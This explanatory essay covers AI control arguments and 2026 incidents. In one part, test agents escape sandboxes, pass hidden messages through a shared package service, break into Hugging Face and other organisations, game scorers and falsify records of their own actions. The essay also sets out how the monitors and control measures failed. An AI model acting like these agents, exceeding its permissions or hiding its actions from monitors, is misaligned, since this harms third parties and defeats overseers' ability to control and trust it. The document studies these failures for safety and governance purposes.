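Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry write about "limits to control" for fully autonomous AI, by which they mean machinery that keeps learning, maintains itself and makes its own replacement parts without needing people. Present AI systems don't qualify, because people still build their chips, supply their power and repair their data centres.

Ellen and Landry argue that such machinery could never control all its own effects. To stay safe for people, it would need a control loop that covered those effects. But monitoring the side effects of one component takes many others, which have side effects of their own and multiply the possible interactions. Checking also takes time, and in a complicated environment a small error can grow beyond correction before the check is finished.

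They combine this with an argument about selection. Hardware parts and software would vary as the machinery repaired and changed itself. Variants whose effects helped them persist would become more common, whatever the system's original aims. Hardware tolerates temperatures, pressures and chemical conditions that people can't survive. The machinery would therefore gradually change the environment toward conditions that suit it, and people would die. Landry estimates this would take less than 500 years.

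They present this as an impossibility, but their explanations for general readers leave out the formal reasoning such a claim would need. The weak step is the inference from "some effects escape control" to "lethal effects escape control". A ship's crew can't control the waves, but it can usually keep the ship afloat. Ellen himself says the question is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary.

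Critics reply that a capable and well-disposed system could cancel small errors as they arose. It could keep backups, use extra resources for safety and avoid working at the limit of its abilities. If new errors add one unit of harm a day and the system removes a tenth of the accumulated harm each day, the total settles at about ten units instead of growing forever. We would need evidence beyond the argument about side effects to know whether people could survive that much harm.

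Landry's side answers that controls fail where nobody thought to look. They cite the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, even though Boeing planes had come under closer scrutiny after two earlier ones were lost. They also say that backups work well in aviation because the software doesn't constantly change, whereas self-sufficient AI would keep rewriting itself. This is a fair objection to easy comparisons with aircraft. But a well-disposed system could limit how fast it changed, and Ellen and Landry haven't shown that selection would always defeat such efforts. The critics, however, assume a well-disposed system, which developers would first have to build and recognise.

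### A test nobody can safely run

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why it is difficult to recognise an AI with good motives. If people rely on a powerful AI's good motives to prevent it from taking over, it could have an opportunity to take over with a real chance of success, since otherwise its motives wouldn't matter. The most direct test would be to give it that opportunity and see what it did, but if it failed, people might be unable to correct the mistake.

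This gap is serious because feedback normally improves through errors. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the problem to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the real conditions beforehand. Engineers can build another spacecraft if they lose one, but a successful AI takeover would end the control loop.

Developers can test a model in safer situations, but they must then predict whether it would behave the same way when the opportunity was real. Carlsmith thinks AI systems might turn out to behave consistently across the two, but that nobody currently knows. Reading a model's motives directly from its internal workings would make the prediction easier, but researchers can't yet do that.

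Developers could also stage fake opportunities for a model to misbehave. This only works if the model can't tell them from real ones, which gets harder to ensure as models become more capable. A convincing fake might need an entire simulated company. Developers would also struggle to counterfeit evidence of the current state of technology, which a model can easily check. And if they train a model not to misbehave in the fakes, it may just get better at spotting them.

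Even perfectly realistic fake opportunities to misbehave might not be enough to catch a model if they are expensive and therefore rare. Suppose a model acts on only 1 per cent of its apparent opportunities, chosen at random. In 20 tests, overseers would have an 18 per cent chance of seeing it misbehave. Over 500 real opportunities, it would have a more than 99 per cent chance of misbehaving at least once.

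Carlsmith doesn't claim the problem is unsolvable. He thinks researchers could learn a lot by studying how motives form in less dangerous models and carry over to new situations. He also observes that most of the difficulty comes from the stakes, not from the system being artificial. Nobody can safely test whether a particular person would refuse absolute power either, and the history of dictators gives little reason to expect it.

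### Restricting access instead of intelligence

Overseers could avoid depending on a system's motives by denying it the opportunity to take over. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, recommends limiting what AI systems can do and know. Luuk, a scientist at Pfizer, describes a system's possible impact with a simple formula:

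*impact = (intelligence × knowledge × access) + (knowledge × access) + access*

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. Access, which Luuk calls "control", means the actions a system can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical connections. A system with an intelligence of 1, knowledge of 0.5 and access of 0.1 has an impact of 0.2. Halving its intelligence lowers its impact to 0.175, while halving its access lowers it to 0.1.

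The formula assumes much of this result, since access multiplies every term. It describes real cases, such as an ordinary ruler who does great damage because he controls an army. But it leaves out the use of intelligence to gain more access, for instance by persuading an administrator to grant it. Luuk deals with this separately.

He also argues that intelligence alone can't produce knowledge of the physical world quickly. Archimedes was brilliant but couldn't have discovered relativity, because he lacked the mathematics and observations it required. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. A superintelligence would choose better experiments, but each would still take time.

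Luuk tests this with a simulation in which agents search for new capabilities. More intelligent agents are better at choosing which ideas to test, but every agent needs the same time per test. An agent that always chose the best available idea needed about 9 units of time in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one, where each test took 100 times as long.

He then added "chokepoints", steps that require an agent to wait for authorisation. In the digital setting, these cut a superintelligent agent's speed advantage over an ordinary agent from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold, because waiting adds the same time for both. For example, if one agent needs 10 days and another needs 80, the first is eight times as fast. If both also have to wait 30 days for approval, they need 40 and 110 days, and the first is only 2.75 times as fast.

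This approach works only if the agents wait for approval. Luuk's simulated agents can't forge an approval, deceive an official or find another route, though these are the kinds of influence that make AI oversight unusual. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation isn't an empirical model of real AI systems, and that access limits can't stop a system that gets past the controls and acts before anyone can respond.

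His answer to persuasion is to divide authority, so that deceiving one person isn't enough. A system with a 30 per cent chance of persuading any one official would have only a 2.7 per cent chance of persuading all three independent officials. But over 100 separate attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would rise to about 94 per cent, so overseers would have to limit repeated attempts and investigate failed ones. The officials would also need separate sources of information, since one false report could mislead all three.

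Luuk rejects limiting intelligence as the main safeguard. He argues that nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence in time if AI improves very quickly, and that limits on access and knowledge would also have time to work if it improves slowly. This is a good objection to weakening a running system, but it is less persuasive against deciding beforehand not to train one. In his own simulation, less intelligent agents made slower progress in every setting. The two kinds of limit can also support each other, because a less capable system would be less likely to find a way around restrictions on its access and knowledge.

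The main exception to Luuk's argument is the purely digital world, where systems can run experiments at computer speed and may need no physical access to do harm. His examples include automated financial transfers and changes to cloud computing systems that need only the right credentials. For these, he recommends putting "physics in the loop" by requiring physical keys and approval from several people for the most important actions.

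Much of AI research falls within this exception. A model that helps develop its successor works mainly with code, data and computing clusters, and its developer has a commercial reason to give it broad access to all three. Large training runs still take time and hardware, so a company could require several people to approve each one in person. Smaller experiments and changes to the monitoring software would still rely on digital permissions, which a capable model might learn to get around.

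## Do failures make the controls stronger?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around their permissions, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the attack as a "warning shot" and sets out new safeguards. If companies learn enough from failures like this one, AI governance could be antifragile, meaning that failures make it stronger. But companies could learn from every failure and still fall behind if new systems bring new flaws faster than anyone fixes the old ones.

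### When errors help

Errors improve a control system only if there are many to learn from and each is small enough to survive. People also have to notice the errors, find and correct their causes, and keep the corrections in place after the alarm has passed, when they look like an unnecessary expense.

Whether a failure strengthens the controls also depends on who suffers it. When a badly run restaurant closes, other restaurants can learn from its mistakes, so the trade may improve even though the owner has lost the business. AI companies can learn from each other's accidents in the same way, but only if someone escapes the harm, and a large enough failure would harm everyone.

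Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, apply Taleb's idea of antifragility to AI safety. They want systems to improve after shocks, whereas resilience only returns a system to its earlier state. They object to testing a system once against a fixed set of threats and treating the result as permanent. Threats change, developers can't imagine every danger, and a system that is never exposed to anything new may lose some of its ability to cope. Jin and Lee want developers to keep exposing systems to rare events under controlled conditions and looking for new kinds of attack, both before and after deployment.

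They also give a mathematical reason to expect surprises, based on how badly a mistaken picture of the world can mislead someone:

*gap = real value of the best plan − real value of the plan that looks best*

Suppose a developer can run a test with or without internet access. The test is worth 10 with access and 8 without. With access, there is a 1 per cent chance that the model escapes and does damage worth 1,000, which lowers the expected value to 10 − 10 = 0. A developer who treats that chance as zero will allow access, even though the expected value is 8 lower than without it.

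Jin and Lee show that, in any setting with at least three possible states and two steps, some misjudgment of probabilities and losses leads to a disastrous choice. They conclude that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex AI systems. But their proof shows only that a dangerous misjudgment is always possible, not that every developer makes one.

More training on familiar data wouldn't correct this developer's mistake, since the data contain no escapes, but controlled exposure could. If the developer ran 100 trials in a secure imitation of the internet, there would be a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one escape, from which the developer would learn that the risk wasn't zero.

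Jin and Lee argue that new weaknesses can appear faster than developers patch old ones, in reply to people who think frequent updates already make controls stronger after failures. For example, users often find ways around a language model's guardrails within days of an update. A more serious objection is that safety calls for caution rather than experiments. Jin and Lee would keep conventional safeguards and confine experiments to simulations or small-scale settings, where people can recover from a failure.

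This research covers AI systems and how to test them, and makes no claim that companies or states improve after failures. An institution is harder to improve than a model. A developer can retrain a model on an attack that worked against it, but a company's managers have to admit that something went wrong, pay for the repair and perhaps let a rival get ahead.

### Two limits on learning

Suppose a company's AI systems have some number of known flaws. Each quarter, incidents lead developers to remove 30 per cent of them, and new models add 5:

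*flaws next quarter = 0.7 × flaws now + 5*

The number of flaws settles near 17, where removals match additions. A company that starts with 40 flaws will improve for about two years, and may credit its failures for the improvement. After that, incidents and fixes continue, but the total stays about the same. To gain from failure, the company would have to remove a larger share of its flaws or add fewer. If it learned to remove half of them each quarter, the number would settle at 10.

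Now suppose the number of new flaws doubles every year, because the company builds more models and gives them more to do. The total then never settles, and soon it doubles every year too. Raising the share removed each quarter from 30 to 60 per cent would cut the total by more than a third, but it would return to its old level about eight months later. Even removing every known flaw each quarter wouldn't stop the growth, because each quarter would bring more new flaws than the last.

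The other limit is survival. If each incident carries a 1 per cent chance of irreversible harm, then:

*chance of surviving 70 incidents = 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 50%*

More incidents give people more to learn from, but also more chances of disaster. This is a good reason for Jin and Lee's restriction to recoverable failures. If the chance of irreversible harm were 0.01 per cent per incident, people would have a better than 99 per cent chance of getting through all 70 incidents without it. The restriction only helps if the test environment contains the failure, and in July 2026 OpenAI's did not.

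### Four warnings before an attack was contained

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on isolated "sandboxes" to contain them. Jin and Lee recommend stress tests much like this one.

The trouble began earlier, during training. OpenAI meant most of its agents (running copies of a model that can use tools and take many steps) to work alone, and many were supposed to have no internet access. But they shared Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 12 May an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. By 26 May, some had also used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

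OpenAI's staff received at least four warnings:

| Warning | Response | Days until initial containment on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May, a team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handle the July outage don't learn how significant this is | 55 |
| On 27 June, a security tool detects scanning of the internal network | Staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, but advise that the run needn't stop | 23 |
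| On 5 July, staff find that agents have crashed Artifactory and gained administrator access | Staff remove credentials, block the known flaw and rebuild the service | 15 |
| On 19 July, a security tool detects unusual account activity | Staff investigate and stop the test | 1 |

The July rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. ExploitGym and similar tests resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through Artifactory, and later that day they started a new message board, writing messages as folder names. Over the next five days, they found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online, exploited flaws in the company's systems, ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

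OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. It died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. That was a week before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test, so OpenAI's intervention didn't end the attack.

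Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when they found they were investigating the same stolen credentials.

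Detection was therefore slow, though a lack of sensors was not the main reason. On 27 June, a tool raised the alarm and staff correctly traced it to the agents, but they misjudged how serious it was, much as bank examiners hesitated over a profitable bank. The people who had noticed the message board in May could have helped, but the leaders handling the response never learned what they knew.

### Diagnosing the cause

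OpenAI's explanation begins with the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. Some of these may have no solution. The 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be persistent, and the longer its agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to try forbidden methods.

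Training had also rewarded such methods. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to access the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI's later review found that agents increasingly probed forbidden parts of their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the main model. They also became more likely to share data with each other through unauthorised channels.

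This feedback loop measured whether agents completed their tasks, so it could strengthen whatever worked, including breaking the rules. The research agents that started the second message board had trained while the first one existed, and OpenAI thinks the training probably made using Artifactory this way more obvious to them. Between May and July, the failures seem to have improved the agents' ability to get around the controls more than the controls themselves.

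OpenAI and METR emphasise different motives for the agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It didn't, so breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the reason for the attack.

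METR also found that agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. OpenAI says the attempts it observed didn't affect the logs that its graders and monitors saw. It found little evidence that agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

The diagnosis is unusually detailed, and outsiders checked part of it. But three investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledges that in some drafting decisions it tried not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

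The investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. METR has since called for independent investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. By then the developer may already be training the next model.

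### New safeguards

OpenAI's first correction, the rebuild in early July, lasted about two days. It removed one way of gaining administrator access, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and training, and they could still write to a shared service.

The corrections after 20 July went much further. OpenAI stopped using the main model, secured its weights, separated risky work from the internet with several independent barriers, and began training models to stop when a task is impossible. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all reinforcement learning (RL, training that rewards a model for good results) and to all evaluations in which its most capable models use tools.

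OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the most promising change, a rule that gives staff who receive one of the most serious alerts 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, staff knew that agents were using a forbidden message board and let them continue. Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop. This is a second-level correction because it changes how people respond to future alarms as well as repairing the flaw that caused this one.

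OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging but not a fair test, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make them better at recognising this behaviour. A new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test. The monitors also depend on agents describing their plans in words, which these agents did quite openly.

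OpenAI did the ExploitGym runs without the instructions and software it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers. In a later test, it found that adding them could make models over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure. A defender of feedback can take this as evidence that large improvements take little effort, but a sceptic can reply that people had failed to apply a control they already had.

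Continuing to apply these lessons will cost money. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use. A company may be less willing to pay for this after a quiet year than in the month after a public embarrassment, especially if its competitors spend less.

### Pauses, restarts and another escape

Right after the incident, OpenAI also paused the use of its most advanced models on research computers wherever the models could run code or reach the internet through tools. It reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

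In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety policy required the company to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

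On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place.

On 20 September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that the agent had bypassed a filter and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and suspended training of its most capable models.

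Detection and first response were much better this time. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. By these dates, the pause began on the day of the escape. But the same kind of failure had recurred only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new requirements.

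During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own configuration, which let them escape from sandboxes, move between systems, communicate across barriers and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these problems and that the teams found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

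This exercise is the best example of antifragility in the 2026 record. OpenAI deliberately caused the failures, watched them and repaired the flaws before training resumed. The exercise also shows how much the August work had missed, despite the weeks OpenAI had spent strengthening and attacking these environments.

Outside checking has lagged behind OpenAI's fixes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October. The next day, OpenAI announced that it had restarted training, which had by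 then been running for about three weeks. The September escape had come after a similar interval, so it was too soon to say the problem wouldn't recur.

*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) described another decision by OpenAI to hold back a product. The company did not go ahead with the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope that its users authorised. This was successful feedforward control, since OpenAI found the fault and acted on it before release. But the fault resembled the one behind the July attack, which OpenAI had begun to train against months earlier and had not yet fixed. Shelving a release also does not address the risks of using the model inside the company.

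### Anthropic's search

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 evaluation transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside company's test environment and broken into the live systems of real organisations.

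Detection was again late. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency (2026) traced the first three breaches to misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anthropic disclosed these breaches on 30 July. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Such incidents are easy to miss. If each of the four appeared in a single transcript, someone who read 1,000 of the 141,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 3 per cent chance of finding any of them. Anthropic found them because OpenAI had made its own failure public, and Anthropic learned from it what to look for. This is the strongest evidence in the record that lessons pass between rivals.

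Anthropic's diagnosis is less complete than OpenAI's. A misconfigured test explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they then attacked real organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. Like the 14-day wait it has announced for new models, these measures give staff more time to notice problems. There is too little evidence to judge whether the problem has recurred, because the fourth incident was found through a continuing review and provides little information about how models behaved after the changes.

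Failures can also pass from one company to another. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. The institute thought this might have happened because nobody had told the agents clearly how they could use the internet.

### Are failures becoming rarer?

OpenAI took 55 days to contain the activity that its staff first noticed in May, and apparently less than a day to respond in September. It also changed its rules, delayed its research and gave up a launch. This supports the defenders' view that feedback can speed up correction. The sceptics have better evidence that failures recur, because agents or models kept finding new ways out after each round of repairs.

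Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether failures are becoming rarer. People are looking harder for incidents than before, so a rising count could mean that agents are misbehaving more or that people are finding more of what they do. After reviewing past activity, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages, uncovered by outside researchers, that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted on a German website over six weeks.

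A better measure would compare the number of incidents with the amount of work that agents do. Suppose a company has four escapes one year and eight the next, while running ten times as many agents. The rate per agent has fallen by 80 per cent, so the company's controls have improved. But the number of escapes has doubled, and this total matters more to the public because each escape may carry some chance of serious harm.

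### From small failures to large ones

The Hugging Face attack, the September escape and Anthropic's four incidents are six failures that caused no irreversible harm. This is weak evidence about the risk, because even if each had carried a 39 per cent chance of irreversible harm, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance that none of the six caused any. The details suggest that the real risk was much lower, because the agents were after credentials, data and test scores, and nothing they are known to have done came close to a catastrophe.

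But those details describe the systems of mid-2026. OpenAI's agents ran on computers that its staff could switch off, and they mostly wrote down what they were doing. They were trying to score well on a test, and many of their runs ended before anyone at OpenAI had connected them to the attack. Some agents refused to join in after seeing others break into a real company. A more capable system with other aims might offer none of these advantages, and its overseers would have to rely on controls that these incidents did not test.

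Larger failures can also disable the means of learning from smaller ones. After July, OpenAI still had its logs, its staff and its access to the computers. But when the agents attacked OpenAI's own systems, they gained administrator control of a research cluster and obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An attacker that used such access to delete the logs or disable the monitoring would leave investigators with much less evidence, making the failure harder to diagnose and correct.

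Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, which similarly held that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. One of the investigators who worked with METR goes further in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a guess, and the September escape has already provided another, smaller warning. But companies can't assume that dangers will keep arriving in order of size, with time to learn from each before the next.

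## Are the rules applied, and are they revised in time?

OpenAI voluntarily repaired its test environments after July 2026. Laws and published commitments are meant to make companies carry out such corrections even when they would rather not. Sceptics expect these rules to arrive late, go unused, and weaken once they become inconvenient. The record up to December 2026 is short, but long enough to check parts of each claim.

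### From proposal to application

The tendency of law to lag behind technology is known as the "pacing problem". Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, trace it to Collingridge and to a 2011 work by the legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues. The dates of the main AI laws give a rough measure of the lag:

| Rule | Proposed | Adopted | Applies from | Proposal to application |
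|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose AI models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 51 months |
| EU duties for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 79 months |
| EU ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent | November 2025 | July 2026 | December 2026 | 12 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
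| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

Even the fastest of these took a year, which is about twice the theoretical limit on delay for a hazard that doubles every four months.

The timing of model releases shows a similar pattern. The European Commission proposed the AI Act almost two years before OpenAI released GPT-4, and legislators had to add the duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after those duties began to apply, and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra ten days after the Commission first used its power to enforce them.

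Legislators can't simply wait for better evidence. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) reports that the panel warned of an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. The panel also counted more than 40 governance frameworks and ethical guidelines worldwide, and found that people rarely test whether these work.

The American state laws require less than EU law does, which helps explain their speed. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act has similar aims and a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315.

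Most of these laws provide for their own review. The Commission must review the EU's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, and evaluate the whole Act every four years from 2029. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", but any change still needs a new law. New York is setting up an office in its financial regulator that will report annually.

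New York revised its AI law, the RAISE Act, before it took effect, so the changes can't have been based on experience with the law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The governor signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the final version limits those fines to $3 million.

### The EU's first enforcement steps

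The EU has the strongest powers of these regulators. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The developers' duties had begun a year earlier, so for twelve months the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the last of those months.

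The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, started quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

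The Commission took longer to ask specific questions about the escapes. On 9 October, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, convened the EU's panel of scientific experts. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she spoke of incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 6 November, 109 days after OpenAI had contained its agents, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a further set of questions about their incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

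In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained why the Commission had to question the companies. She said that they had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The regulator therefore has the same problem OpenAI's leaders had in July, when they didn't know what their own staff had noticed.

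It's also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Some legal experts therefore think the Act doesn't cover them. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

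If the official is right, the Commission can respond to an escape but can do little under the Act to prevent one during testing. If the critics are right, it can't even respond. Legislators wrote the exemption on the assumption that a model does no harm until someone releases it, which the incidents of 2026 have disproved. Correcting the exemption might take another amendment.

### Was the EU's revision learning or relief?

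The EU has already amended the Act once. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, and the final version took effect on 27 July 2026. This took 250 days, which is fast for EU law. In roughly the same period, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 5, with three versions in between.

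The Omnibus took effect six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed them by 16 months for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and by a year, to August 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that compliance was more burdensome than expected because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them.

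This was feedback of a sort, since officials noticed that the timetable wasn't working and changed it. But they had learned about their own preparations, not about the AI systems they meant to regulate. The duties had never applied, so nobody could measure how much harm they prevented, while companies preparing for them could already report their costs. Officials who revise a rule at that stage therefore have evidence for relaxing it but almost none for keeping it.

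The politics of the Omnibus also suggest that it was meant to relieve pressure. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents it as part of an agenda to make Europe more competitive. The EEAS's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* places it among ten such packages, which also cover agriculture, defence, chemicals and cars, so the wider programme didn't start from evidence about AI.

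The new bans are a better example of learning, because legislators saw a harm that the original Act had not banned and added it. The regulation says that people had begun to use AI widely to make child sexual abuse material and sexual images of others without their consent, and it refers to the Act's requirement to keep the list of banned practices under review.

William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a company offering a general image tool breaks the law if the tool can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report. The company therefore has to run a small control loop of its own. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.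 When the ban took effect on 2 December, the Commission's guidelines on applying it were still a draft, open for comment until January.

The Omnibus's bans respond to observed harm, while its postponement mainly relieves companies of a problem that the EU and its standards bodies had created by being late. The postponement also has a lasting drawback, because under the text published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a high-risk system that is on the market before the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore be sold for years without meeting those duties, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

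Legislators did reject an even looser arrangement. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the Commission's original plan to start the duties 6 or 12 months after confirming that standards and other compliance tools were ready. Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates. The Commission's plan was more adaptive in that it responded more to events, but it would also have rewarded slow work on the standards, because each month of delay would have postponed the duties by another month. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

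### Anthropic drops a pledge

Companies can revise their own commitments without legislation. In August 2026, about a month after the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, replaced it with a second version after 13 months and a third after another 16, and made smaller changes in between. The intervals between these major versions were about as long as California took to pass SB 53 and bring it into force.

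The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is the most disputed. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards for its models. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would set the pace and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument is reasonable for a pause that no other developer joins. The old pledge was also hard to apply, because tests often could not settle whether a model was dangerous enough to trigger it.

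Critics replied that the change removed the most important part of the policy. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha makes a related complaint about an earlier Anthropic escape clause. Mengesha approves of stating such conditions openly but points out that this one relaxes a commitment without reducing the harm.

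The new condition also makes the pledge weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. No company has a significant lead then, so none would have to pause. Anthropic itself judges whether it has such a lead.

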